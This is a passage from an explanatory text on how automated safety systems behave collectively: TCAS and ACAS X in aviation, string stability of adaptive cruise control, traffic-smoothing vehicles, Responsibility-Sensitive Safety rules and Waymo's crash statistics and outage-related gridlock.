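Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the two TCAS instructions would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. TCAS had coordinated the two aircraft correctly, but the controller could learn of its instructions only if a crew told him by radio.

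International procedures left pilots to judge whether to follow TCAS or air traffic control. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control priority, while the Boeing crew's training followed FAA guidance, which clearly put the TCAS instruction first. Each crew therefore acted roughly as its own manual or training suggested.

The controller was also covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, a practice managers had allowed for years. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict developing and tried eleven times to phone him. The BFU counted both the staffing and the contradictory TCAS rules among the systemic causes.

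TCAS could reverse its instructions, but the conditions for a reversal were never met while the Tupolev and the Boeing descended together. One condition was a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. EUROCONTROL tested a modification that engineers had developed before the accident and found that the modification would have issued a reversal and separated the aircraft, provided that the Boeing crew complied.

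The BFU recommended in October 2002 that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller instructs otherwise. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gave TCAS priority in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a retelling of the accident. Under the FAA's rules, a controller who learns that a crew is following a TCAS instruction must not contradict it. The BFU also asked ICAO to develop a way to send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically, so that controllers would not have to depend on a radio call.

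The change to the logic took longer. The standard for version 7.1, published in June 2008, added logic that detects when two aircraft are chasing each other up or down and reverses the instructions. It also replaced the spoken phrase "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old phrase always told pilots to climb or descend more slowly, but in many cases in Europe they had done the opposite, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary.

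### ACAS X and the price of an alert

Such repairs are difficult because engineers wrote the TCAS logic by hand over many years. Kochenderfer (2010), in a report for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, noted that the logic contained rules whose justification had been lost. He proposed stating the aims as penalties and having a computer work out the rules from them. This approach became the basis for TCAS's successor, ACAS X.

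ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices under uncertainty. The state *s* includes the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and any instruction already in force. At each step the system chooses an action *a*, such as "climb" or no alert. The model gives the probability of each next state *s*′ and a cost *C* for each action. The lowest expected cost from any state is

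*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s*′)].

The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, when the aircraft have either collided or missed, and works backwards. A full model of the encounter would have too many states. In *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos split it into two smaller problems, one for vertical motion, which the instructions can change, and one for horizontal motion, which they cannot. The solution then fits in memory as a table. In flight, the system looks up the expected penalty for each action and picks the action with the lowest.

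Probabilities matter because radar and altitude readings contain errors and pilots respond differently. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes both difficulties. When the readings fit several states, ACAS X weights the costs by how likely each state is.

An example with invented numbers shows how the penalties affect the system's choices. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.01. Another aircraft is climbing towards an airliner's altitude but may level off below it. An alert now would leave a 0.1% risk of collision, so its expected penalty is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. If the system waits five seconds and the other aircraft levels off, there is no penalty. If the aircraft keeps climbing, a late alert leaves a 0.4% risk of collision, so its expected penalty is 0.01 + 0.004 = 0.014.

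If the chance of levelling off is 80%, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.014 = 0.0028, so the system waits. If the chance is 10%, the expected penalty rises to 0.9 × 0.014 = 0.0126, and the system alerts at once. If the designers raised the penalty for an alert to 0.05, the system would wait in both cases.

The penalty for a collision therefore represents the goal of protecting the people on board. The penalty for an alert partly represents the collective goal, because a needless climb can take an aircraft into someone else's airspace and add to a controller's work. A separate penalty for reversals makes the system less likely to change its instructions, because changes could lead pilots to stop trusting them.

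In this basic form, the penalty for an alert is the same in an empty sky as in a crowded one, whereas the reward in the Ingolstadt traffic simulations included the delay that each car caused. A fixed penalty is much easier to compute, but someone has to choose it. A higher penalty reduces disturbances but increases the risk of collision. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes tuning ACAS X for acceptable everyday operation as well as for safety.

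### Measuring a risk that almost never occurs

Mid-air collisions are too rare for engineers to compare two systems by counting them, a difficulty that also arises when companies try to prove driverless cars safe from miles driven. Katz (2025), in a review of collision avoidance, plots the worldwide rate since 1970 on a scale that ends at one collision per ten million flight hours. Engineers therefore simulate encounters and calculate a risk ratio:

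risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system ÷ probability without it.

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0 means it prevents every near collision. The FAA's safety studies put the ratio for TCAS below 0.1.

Those studies also found that TCAS would cause some new near collisions. The ratio doesn't show these, just as the survival rate didn't show the patients killed by drug B. Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in near collisions without TCAS. A ratio of 0.1 could mean that TCAS failed to prevent 100 of them and caused none, or that it failed to prevent 80 and caused 20 new ones. Engineers can distinguish these cases in a simulation, unlike in a drug trial, because they can run the same encounter with and without TCAS.

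The simulated encounters have to resemble real ones. For EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), researchers started with more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data. They removed the effect of any TCAS instruction a recorded aircraft had received, so that the baseline showed what would have happened without it. They then built a statistical model of these flights and used it to generate close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

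ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners, improved safety by 16% to 24% over TCAS version 7.1 when pilots followed their instructions. When one pilot did not, as happened at Überlingen, the improvement was about 47%. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer instructions.

ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS in some situations. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was slightly more effective when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and both pilots complied. ACAS Xa also issued instructions in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The encounters it missed all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no loss of safety.

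More of the manoeuvres under ACAS Xa exceeded 300 feet. EUROCONTROL expects these to trigger alerts on other aircraft only rarely, because encounters with several aircraft are uncommon. That may well be right, but the FAA's early prediction about disturbance to other traffic also relied on a 300-foot figure and proved too optimistic. The simulations also mostly represent traffic from 2015 and 2016. EUROCONTROL judged ACAS Xa acceptable for European use and recommended monitoring it in service. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* had already added it to the international standards, with effect from 3 November 2022.

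### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on both aircraft died, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, a statement from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

The jet's TCAS warned its crew about 20 seconds before the collision but gave no instruction to climb or descend. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explained to the investigators' board that TCAS gives no such instructions below 900 feet in a descent or 1,100 feet in a climb. Its designers chose these limits to reduce nuisance alerts. Pilots must not manoeuvre on a warning alone, so TCAS could not help much even though it worked as designed. The helicopter had no integrated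 traffic alerting system, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would not have been enough, because ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits. In the investigators' simulations, it warned the jet's crew 8 seconds earlier but gave no instruction. When they lowered the limit to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft that is still in development, cut the risk by more than 50% even with the jet's TCAS unchanged. These figures apply to the circumstances of this accident. A lower limit would probably also cause more alerts near other airports, which the 90% figure does not include.

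The NTSB's final findings put most of the blame outside the two aircraft. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reported that the probable cause began with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. The board also cited the FAA's failure to address known risks, overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, the controllers' workload, and poor Army oversight. The helicopter was flying above the route's published altitude, and its crew believed they had the jet in sight.

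The board issued 50 recommendations, including some to improve collision avoidance equipment and others to redesign helicopter routes. Moving a route is an environment-level control that protects even aircraft with no alerting equipment. It also reduces the number of encounters that require a last-second instruction.

### Three or more aircraft, and drones

TCAS can respond to several threats at once, but it has to find a single instruction that works for all of them. With one aircraft above and another below, it may tell the pilot not to climb or descend. According to the FAA booklet, the chosen instruction may not provide the usual separation from every threat. The coordination messages also pass between two aircraft at a time, so avoiding one aircraft can create a conflict with another.

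Pairwise coordination is mostly adequate for airliners because controllers keep them far apart and three-way conflicts are rare. EUROCONTROL simulated encounters between pairs of aircraft for the same reason. Drones may fly closer together, often without a controller, so pairwise coordination could be much less adequate for them.

Engineers have adapted ACAS X for drones. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a summary from a Massachusetts computing centre, lists one version for large drones (ACAS Xu) and another for small ones (ACAS sXu). ACAS Xu can instruct a drone to turn as well as climb or descend, and the drone can respond automatically. Drone operators in Europe do not have to install either version. A European Union (2025) regulation requires larger turbine aeroplanes to carry TCAS or ACAS Xa but exempts unmanned aircraft.

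European rules instead separate drones mainly before take-off. The EU's 2021 regulation governs U-space, airspace that a country sets aside for managed drone traffic. An operator must obtain authorisation for each flight there from a service provider, which checks the planned route and time against other authorised flights, including those approved by rival providers. If two requests conflict and have equal priority, the one submitted first takes precedence.

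This avoids the three-aircraft problem as long as drones keep to their plans, because the provider compares each new flight with all the others. Wind, faults and unauthorised aircraft can still bring drones too close together, so they also need a way to avoid each other in flight. The first-come rule could also let a company with many deliveries reserve the most useful routes early, leaving smaller operators with delays or detours even if no two drones come close.

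## Adaptive cruise control: cars that are safe alone and cause traffic waves together

Cars on a motorway form chains of hundreds, whereas close encounters between aircraft rarely involve more than two. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), a common feature on new cars, works the accelerator and brakes while the driver steers and watches the road. It holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows down when its sensors detect a slower car ahead. A car with ACC can keep a safe distance and still slow down slightly more than the car in front did. If every car behind does the same, a tap on the brakes can grow into a traffic jam with no visible cause.

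### How one car follows another

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested production cars in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* Carmakers keep their software secret, so the researchers approximated it with a standard formula:

acceleration = *k*₁(gap − standstill gap − *h* × speed) + *k*₂(speed of the car in front − own speed).

The first term corrects the gap, and the second matches the speed of the car in front. The gains *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the car reacts to each. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with *h* = 1.5 seconds and a standstill gap of 10 metres. Its desired gap is 10 + 1.5 × 30 = 55 metres. If the actual gap is 50 metres, the car in front is 1 m/s slower and both gains are 0.2, the car brakes fairly gently, at 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2 m/s².

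Traffic engineers describe following distance by the time headway, which is the time between two successive vehicles passing the same point. The *h* in the formula is the part of the headway that makes the gap grow with speed, and drivers can usually choose between a few settings for it. The rest of the headway is the time it takes to cover the standstill gap and the length of a car. Headway determines how many cars a lane can carry. For example, a headway of two seconds allows 1,800 cars an hour.

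### When a disturbance grows

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car. *Sufficient Conditions for String Stability* (Karafyllis, Theodosis and Papageorgiou, 2025) defines the property so that the same limit on the disturbance holds for a line of any length. Length matters because growth of 1% per car would be hard to notice in a test with two cars, but over 100 cars it would multiply the disturbance by 2.7.

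The formula shows when this happens. Suppose the speed of the car in front rises and falls slightly in a regular wave of frequency *ω*, so that one cycle takes 2π/*ω* seconds. The gap changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two speeds. Differentiating the formula and substituting this rate gives an equation that contains only speeds. The follower's speed then swings in the same rhythm, but *A* times as far, where

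*A*² = (*k*₁² + *k*₂²*ω*²) / [(*k*₁ − *ω*²)² + (*k*₁*h* + *k*₂)²*ω*²].

The disturbance does not grow if the denominator is at least as large as the numerator. Subtracting one from the other gives

*ω*⁴ + *ω*²(*k*₁²*h*² + 2*k*₁*k*₂*h* − 2*k*₁) ≥ 0.

For slow waves *ω*⁴ is negligible, so the expression in brackets must not be negative. Dividing it by *k*₁ gives the condition for string stability when the sensors have no delay:

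*k*₁*h*² + 2*k*₂*h* ≥ 2.

With *h* = 1.5 and both gains at 0.2, the left side is 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, so the line is unstable. Waves with a period of about 21 seconds grow fastest, by 12% per car, so after seven cars the swing in speed is 2.2 times its original size. Engineers can fix this by making the cars react more strongly to relative speed or by lengthening the headway.

| *h* (seconds) | *k*₁ | *k*₂ | Left side of the condition | Largest swing after seven cars | Cars per hour in one lane |
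|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 2.2 times the original | 1,960 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.25 | No growth | 1,960 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.11 | No growth | 1,320 |

The last column assumes a steady 30 m/s and allows a combined 10 metres for each car and its standstill gap. The longer headway reduces the lane's capacity by a third. The stronger reaction doesn't reduce capacity, but it makes the car respond more sharply to errors in its measurement of the other car's speed. Filtering out those errors adds a delay, which makes the line of cars less stable.

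If the car receives its measurements of the gap and of the other car's speed *τ* seconds late, slow waves grow unless

*k*₁*h*(*h* − 2*τ*) + 2*k*₂(*h* − *τ*) ≥ 2.

For the second row of the table, the left side is 2.25 − 1.8*τ*, so a delay of more than about 0.14 seconds makes the line of cars unstable again.

### Tests on real cars

Gunter and colleagues drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers for more than 1,200 miles behind a car that followed set speed patterns. They recorded the cars' positions and speeds by satellite navigation and found the gains, headway and delay that best reproduced each car's behaviour. All seven models were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following-distance settings.

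The fitted sensor delays ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds, but eliminating them would not have satisfied the condition. Without delays, the left side of the condition is between 0.30 and 0.89 for the 14 combinations of car and setting, far below the required 2. The fitted *k*₂ never exceeded 0.34.

The researchers then put seven identical cars with ACC in a line behind a lead car travelling at 50 mph, using the shortest following setting. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph, each car slowed more than the one ahead of it, with the slowdown growing by an average of about 23% per car. The last car slowed by 25 mph, at which point its ACC reached its minimum operating speed and handed control back to the driver. The fitted formula had predicted a drop of only 21 mph.

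In simulations of longer lines, one car model's ACC could not handle more than four vehicles, while another's handled 15. Some simulated gaps between cars shrank to zero, but Gunter and colleagues caution that real cars would not necessarily collide, because they have emergency braking, which the simulation did not include.

These results describe 2018 models, and manufacturers may have improved their software since. The results also don't compare ACC with human drivers. Gunter and colleagues point out that a line of cars with ACC could amplify disturbances, but less than human drivers would.

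### Are human drivers steadier?

In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare real human drivers with simulated adaptive cruise control. They used recordings of 25 people driving in single file on a straight road in Hefei, China. In the run they examined most closely, small changes in speed died out and no traffic wave formed. They then replaced the 24 followers with simulated cars that used the formula and settings from Gunter and colleagues. Behind the same lead car, the simulated line developed six waves of slow traffic.

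Across four such comparisons, the simulated cars used between 2.7 and 5 times as much fuel as the human-driven ones. In the calmest comparison, both lines of cars averaged about 28 km/h, but the simulated cars spent 36% of the time below 5 km/h, compared with 0.3% for the human-driven cars.

The fuel figures are probably much too high for ordinary roads. In the calmest comparison, the simulated cars burned 28.5 litres per 100 km, and their typical acceleration or braking was 6.2 m/s², close to the rate of an emergency stop. Zhou and colleagues limited the system's commands to 3 m/s² and attribute the excess to hard braking in the waves. They describe the fuel figures as results for one calibrated system in a single lane, not as predictions for ACC in general.

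In recordings of 22 production ACC systems, the gap to the car ahead grew almost in proportion to speed, as the formula implies. Human drivers varied their gaps more. Above roughly 24 km/h, the longest gaps they left grew faster than their speed, which gave some drivers room to absorb a slowdown without braking much.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that this variability keeps human traffic smooth and that uniform machines are fragile, a concern that also applies to AI agents built on the same model. Variability may well help, but uniformity cannot be the whole explanation, because the identical cars in the second row of the table damp every wave when they have no delay. The 2018 models caused waves because they combined weak reactions to relative speed with short headways and slow sensing.

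Human drivers do create waves in other conditions. In ring-road experiments, 22 drivers start evenly spaced on a circular track about 260 metres long, and stop-and-go waves soon appear without any obstacle. A circle is a harder test than a straight road because a disturbance keeps returning to the same cars. Even on the straight road in Hefei, human drivers spent 15% of the time below 5 km/h in the run with the strongest disturbance. So whether ACC improves on human driving depends on the traffic as well as the software.

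### Using a few cars to calm the rest

The ring road also provided the first good evidence that automation can remove waves. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put one controlled car among 21 driven by people. The controlled car drove more steadily than the car in front and let the gap between them absorb that car's changes in speed. In three experiments, the spread of speeds across all the cars fell by 81%, 50% and 55%. The number of cars passing a point per hour rose by 14% and 10% in the first two experiments and fell by 2.5% in the third.

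In the third experiment, a strong wave that arrived before any control began raised fuel use by 64% and cut the flow of cars by 19%, compared with the same drivers a little earlier. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) reports 43% less fuel use and 98% fewer episodes of heavy braking on the ring road while the control was active. The wave came back when the control ended.

A ring has one lane and no exits, so other drivers can't overtake the controlled car or pull into the gap it leaves. In November 2022, a group of universities ran a test with 100 automated cars in ordinary rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Piccoli calls it the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway.

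Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) analyse one of the 100 cars, a Toyota RAV4, in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*. Its software calculated three accelerations and used the lowest:

- One kept the car slow enough to stop safely even if the car in front braked as hard as it could, an idea similar to the RSS safe-distance rule for driverless cars.
- Another steered its speed towards an estimate of how fast the traffic would flow without the wave.
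- The last anticipated the other car's movements so that the RAV4 could brake early and gently.

Cameras along the road tracked the surrounding vehicles as the RAV4 passed through a single wave. Speed variance, a measure of how much the vehicles' speeds differed, was 19.6 m²/s² among those ahead of the RAV4 and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 metres behind, a drop of 52%. The waves began to reappear about 600 metres behind it. When Hayat and colleagues included vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead and behind, the variance was 5% higher behind the RAV4 than ahead of it.

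The 52% is therefore a local result for one car and one wave, not the effect of the whole fleet. Vehicles behind the RAV4 also reached the wave later than those in front, by which time it might have weakened anyway. The researchers partly checked for this by looking two lanes over, where the wave continued through the same stretch of road.

If each controlled car calms 600 metres of its lane, and dense traffic has a car every 20 metres, then roughly one car in 30 would have to be controlled. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar share, 4%, in simulation. The control software learned to drive by trial and error on speed recordings from Interstate 24, and fuel savings exceeded 15% on recordings with many waves.

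The software's reward included the energy used by the controlled car and the 24 cars behind it, much as the reward in the Ingolstadt simulations included delays to other drivers. But Lichtlé and colleagues chose a model of human driving that amplifies waves at speeds below about 65 km/h. If real drivers are as steady as those in Hefei, the software would save less fuel.

The controlled cars also left larger gaps, which reduced the number of cars the road could carry. Drivers who changed lanes to fill those gaps restored some of the capacity but also brought back some of the waves. Using fewer controlled cars can leave traffic with less margin for error. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (Bahavarnia and Taha, 2026) searched for the smallest number that would keep simulated traffic on a circular road stable. In one case, 62% of the automated cars could be removed, but the remaining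 traffic lost 92% of its margin for error, so a small change in how people drove could have made it unstable.

### A controller with two guarantees

Calming human traffic with a few special cars would matter less if every car with ACC were string stable. Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis (2026) designed a controller for this purpose in *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees*. They first show that, in the ordinary formula without delay, a car that starts far enough back cannot hit the one in front if its *k*₂ is at least 1/*h*. Such a car also meets the condition for string stability, because 2*k*₂*h* is then already at least 2.

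Unusually, a strict enough safety rule for a single car also prevents traffic waves, but preventing waves does not always guarantee that each car is safe. With *h* = 1.5, for example, a *k*₂ of 0.6 makes the line of cars stable but is below the 0.67 needed to guarantee safety.

The ordinary formula can still make cars exceed the speed limit or accelerate sharply to close a large gap. The new controller uses

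acceleration = (speed of the car in front − own speed)/*h* + *βχσ*(*e*),

where *e* is the actual gap minus the desired one and *β* is a gain. The factor *χ* falls to zero at a standstill and at the speed limit, so that correcting the gap never pushes the car outside that range. The function *σ* limits the reaction to large errors.

The error *e* changes at a rate equal to the relative speed minus *h* times the car's acceleration. Substituting the controller's acceleration cancels the relative speed and leaves −*hβχσ*(*e*). The error can therefore only shrink or stay the same, whatever the car in front does, so a gap that starts out safe remains safe.

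Once the error is zero, the car's speed is a smoothed copy of the speed of the car in front. Each car multiplies the size of a speed swing by 1/√(1 + *h*²*ω*²), which is always below 1, so the swing shrinks. At *h* = 1.5, a 21-second wave loses 9% of its size at each car and is about half its original size after seven cars, instead of 2.2 times its original size.

Theodosis and colleagues tested the controller only in simulations. In one, they replaced the followers in a recorded line of five production cars with simulated cars using the controller, and estimated fuel use fell by 12%. The guarantee requires a car to start with a gap longer than *h* times its speed, so it no longer holds when another driver cuts in too closely. It also assumes instant sensing and brakes that can produce any deceleration the controller commands. The line still remained stable in simulations where the cars'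 acceleration lagged by up to 0.15 seconds.

The proof holds for any headway, so in theory the controller does not reduce road capacity. In practice, sensing delays limit how short the headway can be. For the ordinary formula with the gains from the main simulations, the delay condition requires the headway *h* to be at least 12 times the delay. Even the shortest delay that Gunter and colleagues found, 0.15 seconds, would require a headway of about 1.8 seconds instead of the 0.8 used in most of the simulations. Under the table's assumptions, capacity would fall from about 3,180 cars an hour to 1,690. Higher gains would permit a shorter headway but make the ride rougher.

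String stability is easier to regulate than most collective effects because an inspector can test for it with two cars. The lead car varies its speed, and the car behind fails if its speed varies more. The test would need to include slow speed changes, because an unstable car can pass if the lead car changes speed too quickly. With *h* = 1.5 and both gains at 0.2, waves with periods shorter than about 14 seconds die out, and only slower ones grow. The studies of ACC do not establish whether any regulator or industry standard already requires such a test.

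## Robotaxi fleets: fewer injuries, new kinds of gridlock

A robotaxi, or driverless car for hire, can't hand control back to a driver as adaptive cruise control can, so engineers have to decide in advance what counts as safe driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology.

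RSS translates the legal duty of care into limits on how a car may move, so it doesn't depend on how well off a person would otherwise have been. A car that keeps to these limits should never cause a crash, but it can still be hit by others, for example when it is boxed in on a motorway and can't get out of the way. The rules are not to hit anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on right of way, to take care where the view is limited, and to avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

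### How much room a safe car needs

The first rule becomes a minimum gap between two cars in a lane. Suppose the leader brakes hard without warning, and the follower keeps accelerating until it reacts. The follower can still stop in time if the gap is at least

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*).

Here *v* is the follower's speed, *u* is the leader's, and *ρ* is the follower's response time. The follower accelerates at no more than *a* during that time and then brakes at no less than *b*. The leader brakes at no more than *B*.

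If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 3 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the safe gap *d* is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. When the actual gap shrinks below *d*, the follower has *ρ* seconds to react and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

This provably works because two cars cannot collide unless the gap between them first becomes unsafe, and at that moment the follower still has just enough room to stop. Every dangerous episode therefore ends without a collision, and the next one starts from a safe gap. If all road users kept to the assumptions and responded this way, there would be no collisions, a state that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". They extend the argument from a single lane to junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later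 set out formal theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching head-on.

The guarantee fails if the leader brakes harder than *B*, perhaps because it has better tyres, or if a wet road prevents the follower from braking as hard as *b*. It also requires accurate sensors, which the engineers treat as a separate problem.

A car with many neighbours applies the rules to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the rules never require opposite actions. If a car also had to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

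The safe gap takes up road space. The table assumes cars 5 metres long travelling at a steady 20 metres per second, with the response time and acceleration unchanged.

| Rule for the gap | Gap (metres) | Vehicles per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap of 1.5 seconds | 30 | 2,060 |
| RSS, *b* = 4, *B* = 8 | 43 | 1,500 |
| RSS, *b* = 6, *B* = 8 | 24 | 2,490 |
| RSS, *b* = 4, no limit on the leader's braking | 68 | 980 |

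With the original numbers, the rule that makes each car safe reduces the lane's capacity by 27% compared with a 1.5-second gap. A car that could guarantee harder braking would more than recover the loss. The most cautious assumption, that the car ahead might stop instantly, halves the capacity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues knew about this trade-off and wanted regulators to choose the numbers, which would set the road's capacity as well as its safety. The formula does not address string stability.

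### Counting crashes that seldom happen

The Mobileye engineers wanted a proof partly because counting crashes takes a long time. If crashes happen at random at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. A company therefore needs about 3/*r* miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars crash at a rate below *r*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

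Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or roughly 30 million miles. By the rule of three, a company needs 90 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers, and 90 billion to show that they are a thousand times better. If one fatal accident occurs, the first figure rises to about 140 million miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argued that the count should restart whenever the planning software changes.

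Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the most mileage from which to judge safety. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo considers that too few miles to detect a difference in deaths, but enough to detect one in injuries.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
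|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because that count is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark.

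Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in three of the five areas. For each, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the true crash rate. In Los Angeles, with 67.1 million miles driven, the limit is 0.045 per million miles, far below the human rate of 0.15. In Austin, with 21.1 million miles, it is 0.14, just below the human rate of 0.17. In Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, it is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the lack of serious-injury crashes there could easily be due to chance. In an earlier update, Waymo calculated that human drivers would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta.

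### How fair is the comparison?

The benchmark matters as much as the count. Waymo starts with police records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. It then makes three main adjustments:

- It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed car per 100 miles, and a robotaxi company's data are of the second kind.
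- It gives more weight to the parts of a city where its own cars drive most, because human crash rates vary from street to street.
- It raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.

Without the last adjustment, the injury benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%. The airbag figures have no such adjustment and still show an 82% reduction, so under-reporting can't explain the result. The data don't allow an adjustment for time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it represents current traffic rather than a sober person in a new vehicle. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

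Waymo did the crash analysis itself, but it published the results in peer-reviewed papers and used crash reports that anyone can check. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. A more serious limitation is that Waymo, to match the police data, counts a crash only if something touched its car. If a robotaxi stops in a lane and a van swerves around it into a cyclist, Waymo does not count the crash.

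The comparison also excludes freeway driving, which has gone badly. In November 2026 Waymo recalled more than 4,400 cars after 11 of them drove into closed freeway lanes, three of those after a software update meant to reduce the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that California has barred the company from the state's freeways. Because the cars share software, a fault found in one usually affects thousands, although a working repair also reaches them all.

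Some harms involve no crash. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports a passenger's account of sitting for about ten minutes in a Waymo that would not move while two vandals smashed the windscreen. CNN collected records of hundreds of incidents in which the cars entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians or got in the way of emergency crews. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the findings and Waymo's reply that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That reply is reasonable for independent mistakes but much weaker for mistakes that many cars make in the same hour.

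### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at its peak, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

The cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person at a remote centre to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the requests arrived in a sudden spike. A backlog formed, and cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Waymo had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when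 it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Asking is sensible for one car at one dark junction, because it delays the drivers behind by perhaps a minute and may prevent a collision. The delay grows with the number of cars that ask at once, which a test of a single car would never show.

Remote assistance can fail quickly when many cars need help at once. Suppose 30 assistants each need two minutes to handle a request. If requests arrive one at a time, no car waits for an assistant. If 100 cars ask at the same moment, the assistants clear 30 every two minutes, so the last ten cars block their lanes for eight minutes. Ordinary demand is a poor guide to this risk. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, an average of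 just over one stop a minute across the whole state.

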